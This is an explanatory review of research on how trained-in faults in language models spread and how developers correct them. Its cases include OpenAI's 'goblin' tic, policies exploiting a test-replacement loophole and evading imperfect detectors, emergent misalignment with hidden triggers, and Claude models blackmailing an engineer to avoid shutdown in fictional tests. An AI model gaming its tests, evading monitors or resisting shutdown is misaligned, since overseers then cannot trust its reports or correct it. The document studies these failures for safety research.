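OpenAI had to correct a rewarded habit in models that the public was already using. According to its April 2026 account, users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

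The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option added a prompt telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. By those figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

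A prompt asking for playful language will produce some odd metaphors by itself. To see whether training had added more, OpenAI staff compared outputs with and without creature words that a model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

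This comparison holds the task fixed, but the answers may differ in more than their creature words. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured playfulness, with creature words as only one way to earn it. Scoring the same answer with and without a goblin would show whether the reward favoured the word itself, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

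### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when staff tracked creature words during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. The absolute increases would have been very different. For example, if 8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mentioned a goblin, and training doubled both rates, the Nerdy rate would rise by 8 percentage points and the other rate by only 0.1. The smaller rise would be hard to notice in any one conversation, but responses without the prompt make up nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

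OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry the habit from one round of training to the next. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, so the model writes those words more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The model learns the creature words from these examples, even without the Nerdy prompt or a reward for goblins.

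A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Staff also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 never shipped with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. The loop of reused answers would explain this, but so would direct training on the faulty Nerdy reward. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's training included that reward. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, such as two copies of the model trained with and without the reused answers, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

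### A controlled version in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a goblin habit spreads under controlled conditions. They had a language model answer ordinary requests as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins, then trained small open models on the answers. Every training example included a fixed system prompt (text placed before the user's request). The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins, averaged over three persona prompts used in training.

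| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt alone barely affected behaviour outside the persona. After earlier goblin training without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the goblin rate outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. One prompt the team tested was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and training with it alone also produced a habit that mostly stayed within the persona.

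Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences a model's behaviour under every prompt. Training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so the habit spreads, while training in a more distant context mostly changes something specific to that context. In their two models, the further a training prompt's activations were from the default, the more the habit tended to stay within that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59.

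If OpenAI's models work the same way, reusing goblin-filled answers without the Nerdy prompt could have taught the habit directly and made the effects of any later Nerdy training more likely to spread.

These goblin experiments used example answers, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems, with a prompt describing it as an expert programmer. The model could get full reward for a wrong solution by supplying its own test function. After training, it did this on 49.8% of problems with the programmer prompt and 41.8% with no system prompt. A rewarded habit can therefore spread beyond the prompt used in training, even if nobody reuses the model's answers as examples, though cheating on a coding test is a different habit from using a favourite word.

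The team also limited the spread during training by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when no system prompt was present. For a model trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the coding experiment, where the habit came from a reward, a similar penalty cut cheating to 0.2% of problems even under the programmer prompt used in training. Such a penalty might therefore have confined the creature mentions in OpenAI's models to the Nerdy personality, or largely prevented them there too.

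### Corrections to the cause and to the output

OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points.

| Correction | What it changes | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompts available to ChatGPT users | Output |
| Removing the reward signal | What later training reinforces | Cause |
| Filtering creature words from training data | The examples that later models learn from | Cause |
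| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's prompt in one product | Output |

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March and attributes a subsequent drop in GPT-5.4's creature words to that decision. Based on the earlier figures, total mentions would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users began to see goblins only as often as everyone else, even with no change to the model's weights. The Nerdy prompt could still bring the habit back, so a lower total doesn't show that the model has lost it.

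Removing the reward stops later training from reinforcing creature words, but it would not by itself remove the old answers from the fine-tuning data. Filtering the data for creature words removes those answers, but it would leave equally whimsical metaphors about other things, such as teapots. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, the remaining examples could still teach the rest of the style. Because OpenAI made both changes, a drop in later models' use of "goblin" would not show which one had worked.

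### An instruction that users can delete

Both changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress this. The public learned of the instruction when OpenAI posted Codex's files online. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, it appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

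OpenAI then published a command that lets users who want the creatures back switch off the correction. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest.

OpenAI did not publish counts with and without the instruction, but there is other evidence that the habit persisted. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without any such instruction and saw more goblins, gremlins and trolls. If the instruction works in Codex, an evaluator who tests GPT-5.5 only there would see few mentions of creatures and could wrongly conclude that the habit was gone. The instruction would then conceal the habit in the sense used here, although OpenAI was open about what it had done.

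An instruction can also fail while it is still in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request, then added a prompt telling it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, but the model had accepted none before training. In their coding experiment, the trained model cheated more often when a prompt forbade reward hacking (53.6% of problems) than when it had no system prompt (41.8%).

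These results may not carry over to GPT-5.5, which is much more capable and may follow instructions better. The team included OpenAI's creature ban among the prompts for testing the goblin habit, but the averages across prompts do not show how well the ban worked on its own.

### Whether later models still have the habit

OpenAI addressed the cause of the habit by removing the reward and filtering the data, but whether this ended it is still unclear. Counts from models trained after those changes would help show this. OpenAI's account stops at GPT-5.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It reports few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. For OpenAI's models, it describes the company's own before-and-after examples and some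 users' impressions, but no count of creature words.

*goblin mode 24 hours later*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, describes a quick check of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers to each question. The test is too small to settle whether the preference was removed or only hidden. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. It also never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 looked more suspicious because it chose "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for a favourite word beginning with G and ending with N. The post took the results as evidence against the idea that training from human feedback had caused the habit, and leaned towards explaining it as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

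The test had little chance of finding the habit that OpenAI describes. If 1% of a model's responses mention a goblin, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. Most of the questions also asked directly about creatures or fantasy, while the habit was to use creatures as metaphors in answers about something else. A better test would count creature words in thousands of ordinary conversations and coding sessions, with no ban in the prompt. Adding the old Nerdy prompt to some of them would show whether that prompt still produces more goblins than it does in a comparable model that never had the reward.

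Even then, counting uses of "goblin" would miss the same problem in different words. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments. For example, if a model replaced its goblin metaphors with equally forced ones about teapots, the count would still fall.

### A habit of wording or a preference about outcomes

Overusing a word may be a simpler tendency than a preference about outcomes, such as wanting a user's approval. Training can make "goblin" more likely in certain contexts without giving the model any goal that involves goblins. In the LessWrong test, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten answers when it had no system prompt, so it used the word often without rating goblins favourably. With the Codex prompt, which contains the ban, it called them "good" all ten times. That prompt also contains many other instructions, so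 the reversal can't be attributed to the ban, but it does show that one-word answers are weak evidence of a stable preference.

The word "goblin" is also unusually easy to find. A developer can search for it in training data, delete the examples and count how often it still appears in the model's answers. No list of words identifies flattery or overconfidence, because a model can express either in many different ways. Even if OpenAI's filter did end the goblin habit, the same approach might fail on flattery and overconfidence.

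## Penalising exploits while the policy trains

OpenAI corrected the goblin habit after its models had learned it. A developer who knows about an exploit in advance can act sooner, by flagging answers that use the exploit as the policy writes them. If the flags work, training never reinforces the exploit, and there may be no preference to remove later. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares several ways of doing this on a task with a known loophole.

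### A coding task with a loophole

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It trained with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The policy was told in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that defining its own run_tests() would replace the real tests.

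An answer counted as an exploit if it passed the policy's own tests but failed the real ones. Before training, Qwen exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers. In every unprotected run, the policy found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the policies exploited it in 79% of answers to new problems, and another 14% of answers solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The new problems used other names for the test function, so the policies had not just memorised one name.

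### Penalties, screening and permission

A penalty subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing. Screening drops flagged answers from the update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them. Inoculation prompting doesn't flag answers, but instead trains the policy with a prompt that permits or requests the exploit. The prompt is removed after training, in the hope that the policy has learned to exploit only when a prompt allows it.

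The flags came from four sources: the true labels, true labels with random errors added, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's activations) and a language model acting as judge. The team ran each setting three times, measuring exploit rates with the loophole open and coding scores with it closed.

| Source of flags | Accuracy in training | Exploit rate with penalty | Exploit rate with screening | Coding score |
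|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% | Above a policy trained without the loophole |
| Labels with errors | 90% | 15% on average, from one failed run | Higher than with penalty | Penalty costs more than screening |
| Labels with errors | 70% | No run above 20% | Higher than with penalty | Penalty costs more than screening |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% | One of three runs failed | Better than with the judge |
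| Judge | About 50% | No run above 20% | Two of three runs failed | Clearly reduced |

When the flags were imperfect, penalties prevented more exploitation than screening did, but screening preserved more coding ability. At equal flag accuracy, screened policies solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems.

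The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits. Using it as a penalty therefore gave some protection but also punished many honest solutions. When heavy screening drops most of the answers, though, the few exploits it misses have a large influence on the update.

Permissive prompts gave only partial protection. Some runs ended with low exploit rates, but in others the policy learned the exploit almost completely, and the most protective prompt lowered coding scores the most. The permission may also leave behind a cue that later brings the behaviour back.

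### Why a mostly accurate penalty can fail

The failed penalty run had labels that were 90% accurate. *Steering RL Training* traces the failure to the size of the penalty, and the reward arithmetic shows why. Let a be the accuracy of the flags and s the share of problems that the policy can solve honestly. The average rewards are:

exploit = 0.5 + 3 − 3a

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

An exploit loses 3 points when the flag is right, and an honest attempt loses 3 points when the flag is wrong. Honest attempts therefore score higher on average only if s is greater than 2(1 − a).

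When flagging is 90% accurate, an exploit earns 0.8 on average, and the policy must solve more than 20% of problems for honest attempts to earn more. Qwen solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so the two strategies were nearly tied, and the exploit earned more on harder problems. Raising the penalty to 4 would reduce the exploit's average reward to −0.1, which is less than an honest attempt with no chance of success would earn. It would also punish wrongly flagged solutions more heavily.

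At 70% accuracy, the policy would have to solve 60% of problems, yet none of the three penalty runs at that level ended with a high exploit rate. Three short runs may have been too few to reveal the problem.

### What an open loophole shows

The team tested the policies with the loophole open and no penalty in force, so an exploit rate near zero means that a policy left a working exploit unused. This is much better evidence than a rate of zero with the loophole closed, which every policy would have had, including those that exploited it constantly during training.

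But the test does not show why the policy left the exploit unused. A policy that never discovered the loophole would get the same result as one that learned to avoid it. The untrained model also gets this result, though it has had no training against exploits. Because the test used the same loophole as training, it also cannot show whether the policy would exploit a different one.

The 79% rate is ambiguous too, because it may reflect one learned trick and not a general preference for cheating. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen models on one set of coding exploits and testing them on others. The models' exploit rate on the new set rose significantly only when a prompt explicitly asked for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised to new exploits much more readily. A penalty that works on Qwen may therefore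 be preventing a narrower habit than it would need to prevent in other models.

### Longer runs, and more of them

The same team returned to the task a year later with ten runs per setting, each twice as long. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Screening with true labels, which had looked almost perfect, failed in four of ten runs. At that failure rate, three runs in a row would all succeed about 22% of the time, so the earlier result could easily have been luck.

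Screening had removed every answer labelled an exploit, but the label did not cover answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in the update and earned the full reward, so training reinforced the same habit of replacing tests that had produced the exploits.

Detectors without access to the true labels did worse. When the team based the penalty on a judge, or on a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception, most runs still ended in exploitation. A detector's accuracy before training did not predict the result well. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Simulated detectors with random errors did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues,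 2026) also found that training against an imperfect detector can produce a model that merely escapes detection. In that study, a large enough penalty combined with a strong enough KL term reliably produced honest policies.

The probe in the 2025 benchmark had probably done better because its training data included exploits of this loophole. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on answers from runs that had learned the exploit, and it suppressed exploitation in new runs. A developer can build such a probe only after finding the exploit and letting some policies learn it. Dynalize's evolving penalties likewise can address an exploit only after it appears.

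Penalties equal to half the reward for a correct solution did not stop the exploit. Larger ones worked better, but when the team doubled the penalty and scaled it to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost no correct answers.

Even without a detector, fewer runs learned to exploit the loophole when the problems were easier. On a set where Qwen initially solved 49% of problems, 60% of unprotected runs learned the exploit, compared with 100% on the standard set. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set barely changed the result. An exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, so when most answers in a group are correct, it scores little above the group average and GRPO reinforces it only weakly.

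A penalty can stop an exploit without making the policy behave like one trained on a sound reward. In another task, the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts in a short biography, so the policy invented facts. The best judge-based penalty stopped this exploit almost entirely. On average, a reference text supported 11% of claims without a penalty and 32% with it, compared with 49% for policies trained on a balanced reward.

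### Honest answers that taught the exploit

Training can also strengthen an exploit even when every final answer is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. When a system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it special-cased in 28% of answers.

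The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only the honest ones. They used a language model to detect special-casing, then checked the data by hand and removed two or three exploits that it had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt and another with the urging removed from the prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the original prompt exploited the tests less than before. The copy trained without the urging exploited them more, even though it had seen no exploiting answers in training. It exploited them nearly as often as a model trained only on exploits with the original prompt. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because training on exploits with that prompt may teach a model to exploit mainly when prompted to.

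The proposed explanation is that the model learned the tendency from its own written reasoning, which each example included along with the answer. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. It had written this reasoning in response to an instruction in the original prompt. Training on the reasoning with that instruction removed taught the model to think about passing the tests unasked, which sometimes led to an exploit on new problems.

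A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text doesn't obviously show them. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o exploited the tests more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini exploited them less, having started with high exploit rates. But in every model, training without the urging led to more exploitation than training with it. Subliminal learning therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

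These results do not show that training reinforced hidden computations. The reasoning was part of the text the model learned to reproduce, and the filter checked only the answers. The team had not trained a model on the answers alone, which would show whether the written reasoning was necessary. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought it was almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests.

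No direct replication appears to have been published. The closest parallel is the failure of screening with true labels, where selecting answers by outcome also left a related tendency in the training data. Qwen produced no separate reasoning in those runs, so the tendency must have come through the code and comments in its answers. Azarbal later worked on a method that reverses the mismatch by having the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training it on those answers under a more permissive prompt.

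### When prevention differs from suppression

A low exploit rate can mean that the tendency never formed, or that it formed but the policy does not show it when evaluated. The first explanation is more plausible on the coding task, because Qwen almost never exploited the tests before training and the penalty applied from the first step.

A penalty cannot prevent a tendency that the model already has. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen to answer patients' questions with a reward that gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Before this training, the model already agreed with wrong suggestions some of the time. Improved detectors cut the rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of policies trained without the half credit. They stopped the flawed reward from adding to the sycophancy, but may not have removed what was there before. None of these experiments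 introduced a penalty after a policy had fully learned an exploit, so they do not show how much it helps to start early.

The detector needs to be most accurate on the answers that the policy writes as it changes, because every missed exploit earns the full reward. Even a perfect detector prevents only the behaviour that its label covers. Training can still reinforce the habit of replacing tests if the label covers only failed solutions, or reasoning about how to pass the tests if it covers only dishonest answers. A developer could also select on the reasoning, but that would require a second detector, which a policy might also learn to evade.

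## Further training on good behaviour

When a policy already misbehaves, developers often train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They don't need a list of exploits to do this, but each example directly encourages good behaviour only on prompts like its own. How far the improvement spreads to other prompts depends on what the examples have in common with the original fault and on what else the policy learns from them.

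### Diluting bad examples with good ones

Training a model on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, saw models give dangerous advice, lie about facts and praise Nazis. One proposed remedy was to mix the insecure code with a larger amount of harmless conversation.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and asked the models eight open questions, including how to make a quick buck. They took 100 answers to each question from every model, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

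| Model | No system prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate under the coding prompt by less than 3 percentage points. The harmless data had improved the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation but barely changed it in the coding context. All the bad examples were code and the good ones were general conversation, so a model could fit both by behaving differently in each context.

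Under the coding prompt, the model misbehaved even when the questions were about money, marriage or ruling the world, and its answers were as extreme as those of a model trained on insecure code alone. Other cues also triggered the misbehaviour, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. When the team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

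Good examples in the same format as the bad ones might make this split less likely. To test this, the team trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The split was less clean in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to some questions that did not mention the sea.

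### Adding good examples afterwards

In the experiment described in the opening section, GPT-4o was trained on harmless conversation after the insecure code, which worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 examples, it gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the prompt. A model never trained on the insecure code gave none.

The order probably matters because a mixture keeps reinforcing the insecure code until training ends, while a second round does not reinforce it. The pattern also appeared with a different set of harmless conversations and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which still misbehaved under the coding prompt after about 43,000 examples.

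More misalignment remained after training in a more realistic case that Dubiński and colleagues cite. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used chat prompts to safety-train models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Misbehaviour can also depend on context in a model that nobody has tried to correct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot in an ordinary conversation. It agreed to such requests when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. A developer who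 tested only ordinary conversations would have missed this misbehaviour.

### Hidden preference or unfinished training

GPT-4o's 0.41% counts as concealment in the sense used here, but calling it that doesn't explain why the tendency remains. The second round of training may have been weakening the tendency in every context but stopped too early, or it may have corrected the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation and left a separate tendency tied to code.

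The counts are too small to decide between these. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, giving 2,400 answers per condition before incoherent ones were removed. A rate of 0.41% is therefore about ten answers, and a tenth of that rate is about one answer.

In the original work by Betley and colleagues, a coding cue raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%, roughly threefold, before any correction. If further training had shrunk both rates in proportion, a rate of 0.41% with the cue would go with about 0.13% without it, or three answers in 2,400. A sample of that size would then contain one such answer or none about 20% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the prompts in the two studies may have differed. The tenfold ratio is therefore weak evidence that the second round of training made the tendency depend on a cue.

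The trend during training favours the first explanation. The rate under the coding prompt fell substantially as the number of harmless examples grew, even though the examples were general conversation. They should have had little effect on the coding tendency if it were entirely separate. The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is evidence for the second explanation, since four times as much data did not fully remove the behaviour.

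For GPT-4o, then, the misbehaviour that remained after the second round seems better described as unfinished training. That description does not fit the models trained on mixed data. One model whose training data was 80% harmless still misbehaved on more than a fifth of questions under the coding prompt, and it had learned to do so from the same data that made it look safe.

Even a low remaining rate of misaligned answers could matter in a widely used product. At 0.41%, about 4,100 of every million answers would be misaligned, although the eight questions are more likely than most coding requests to elicit misbehaviour.

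### What permissive prompts leave behind

Inoculation prompting, which uses permissive prompts during training, gave only partial protection in the coding task with a loophole. If the method works as intended, the permissive prompt becomes a cue for the bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how strong and broad that cue is. One dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction. After training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt contained that instruction.

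The team then trained ten more models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without that prompt. The rate was close to 100% with the prompt, excluding one model in which the method had failed. Training with this permission had made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but much more reliable when someone repeated the prompt.

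Some of the other cues were hard to predict. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", but that prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without permission, so it can have this effect without inoculation. The permissive prompt is a clearer example of an effect of inoculation, because it lowered the rate to zero in models trained without permission.

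The range of prompts that revived the persona depended on how the permission was worded. When the permission instead asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might give, only that prompt and close paraphrases revived the persona. A specific permission may therefore leave a narrower set of triggers than a vague one, though the team tried only two permissions.

The same problem appeared with insecure code. GPT-4.1 was trained on it with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant, and later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that called it truthful. Models trained on secure code did not. Another dataset contained requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after training on it, but when Dubiński and colleagues asked their questions in a classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned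 answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

In these experiments, the models learned from text they had not written. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, called on-policy data, and often includes written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features with wrong answers to trivia questions, which a prompt had requested. The table shows misalignment on the eight open questions when that prompt was present.

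| Model trained | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, then stripped of it | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which was kept | 3.1% |

A model that already gives wrong answers when a prompt asks for them has less to learn from training on those answers. This may be why training GPT-4.1 on its own answers left about half as much misalignment, and none under harmless variants of the prompt. In a similar test, this kind of on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

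Most of the improvement, 12.1 of 15.3 percentage points, appeared even with the reasoning removed, so something about the answers or their format must account for that part. The proposed explanation for the effect of reasoning, that it gives an innocent motive such as the user wanting a wrong answer, could account for only the remaining 3.2 points.

These results help explain why Anthropic has reported more success. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trained on its own answers and reasoning. However, they tested the model without the permissive prompt, so the reduction does not show how it would behave if the prompt were restored.

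### What preference training changed inside a small model

A low rate of bad answers could mean that training removed the mechanism that produced them, or that the mechanism is still there but no longer triggered. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small language model that often continues a prompt with abuse, to find out which had happened.

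Each layer of the network contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

block output = Σ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the list of activations entering the block. Each vector vᵢ makes certain words more or less likely, and its partner kᵢ determines which inputs trigger it. The function g is close to zero when x and kᵢ do not match. To find the vectors behind the abuse, the team trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and searched for vᵢ that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Several of these made swear words or insults more likely.

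Lee and colleagues then trained the model directly on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, using the method of Rafailov and colleagues. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Small adjustments throughout the earlier layers shifted x so that it matched the toxic vectors' kᵢ less often. The team suspects that the KL term caused this, because it discourages large departures from the original model.

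The team then multiplied seven of the kᵢ by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The toxic vectors could therefore still produce abuse. The result is weaker evidence that training had worked by bypassing them, since a tenfold increase might make any model with those vectors more toxic.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues later revised the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025). They found that reduced activity in the toxic vectors accounted for only a minority of the drop in toxicity, in GPT-2 medium and in newer models. Most of the drop came from small changes spread over many other neurons. The toxic vectors were still in the network, however, and someone with access to the weights could still use them.

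### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers of current models cannot usually trace a fault to a few vectors, so they judge a correction by how far the improvement spreads. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the models worked as agents with a goal, they sometimes pursued it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down.

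The team first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which it behaved well. They then tried training it to advise users who faced dilemmas of their own. The advice data contained only conversations, and the AI never had to act in them itself. The table gives average misalignment on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

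| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on the first set of responses barely helped, even though all of them avoided the unethical option. To get better ones, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight when it wrote its responses, then removed the instructions before training. Azarbal and colleagues had used the same method with an instruction that urged GPT-4o-mini to pass tests, and training made it exploit tests more. In both cases, the model learned the behaviour that the instruction had encouraged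 and showed it even without the instruction.

The two corrections differed more outside the test than on it. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, even when it brought the test score close to zero, while the model trained on advice had the best overall audit score. A developer who relied on the test alone would have rated the two corrections as equally good, although training on similar dilemmas had made the test useless for detecting misbehaviour elsewhere.

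Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison supports the experiment's result but is not controlled, because the two models also differ in size and in much of their training.

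Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the team left out this final rewrite, training lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 19%. The dilemmas that resembled the test were not rewritten this way, so nobody knows whether they would have generalised better if they had been. The results therefore do not quite show that corrective data should look as little like the test as possible.

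### Teaching the principles behind the examples

Kutasov and colleagues think the fault came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. In their view, when the model faced an unfamiliar dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

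If those expectations were the problem, it might be possible to change them directly. The team trained models on invented articles about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories targeted the test dilemmas. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

The correction was far from complete, since 19% remained. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Training had taught them about a character that they did not fully adopt.

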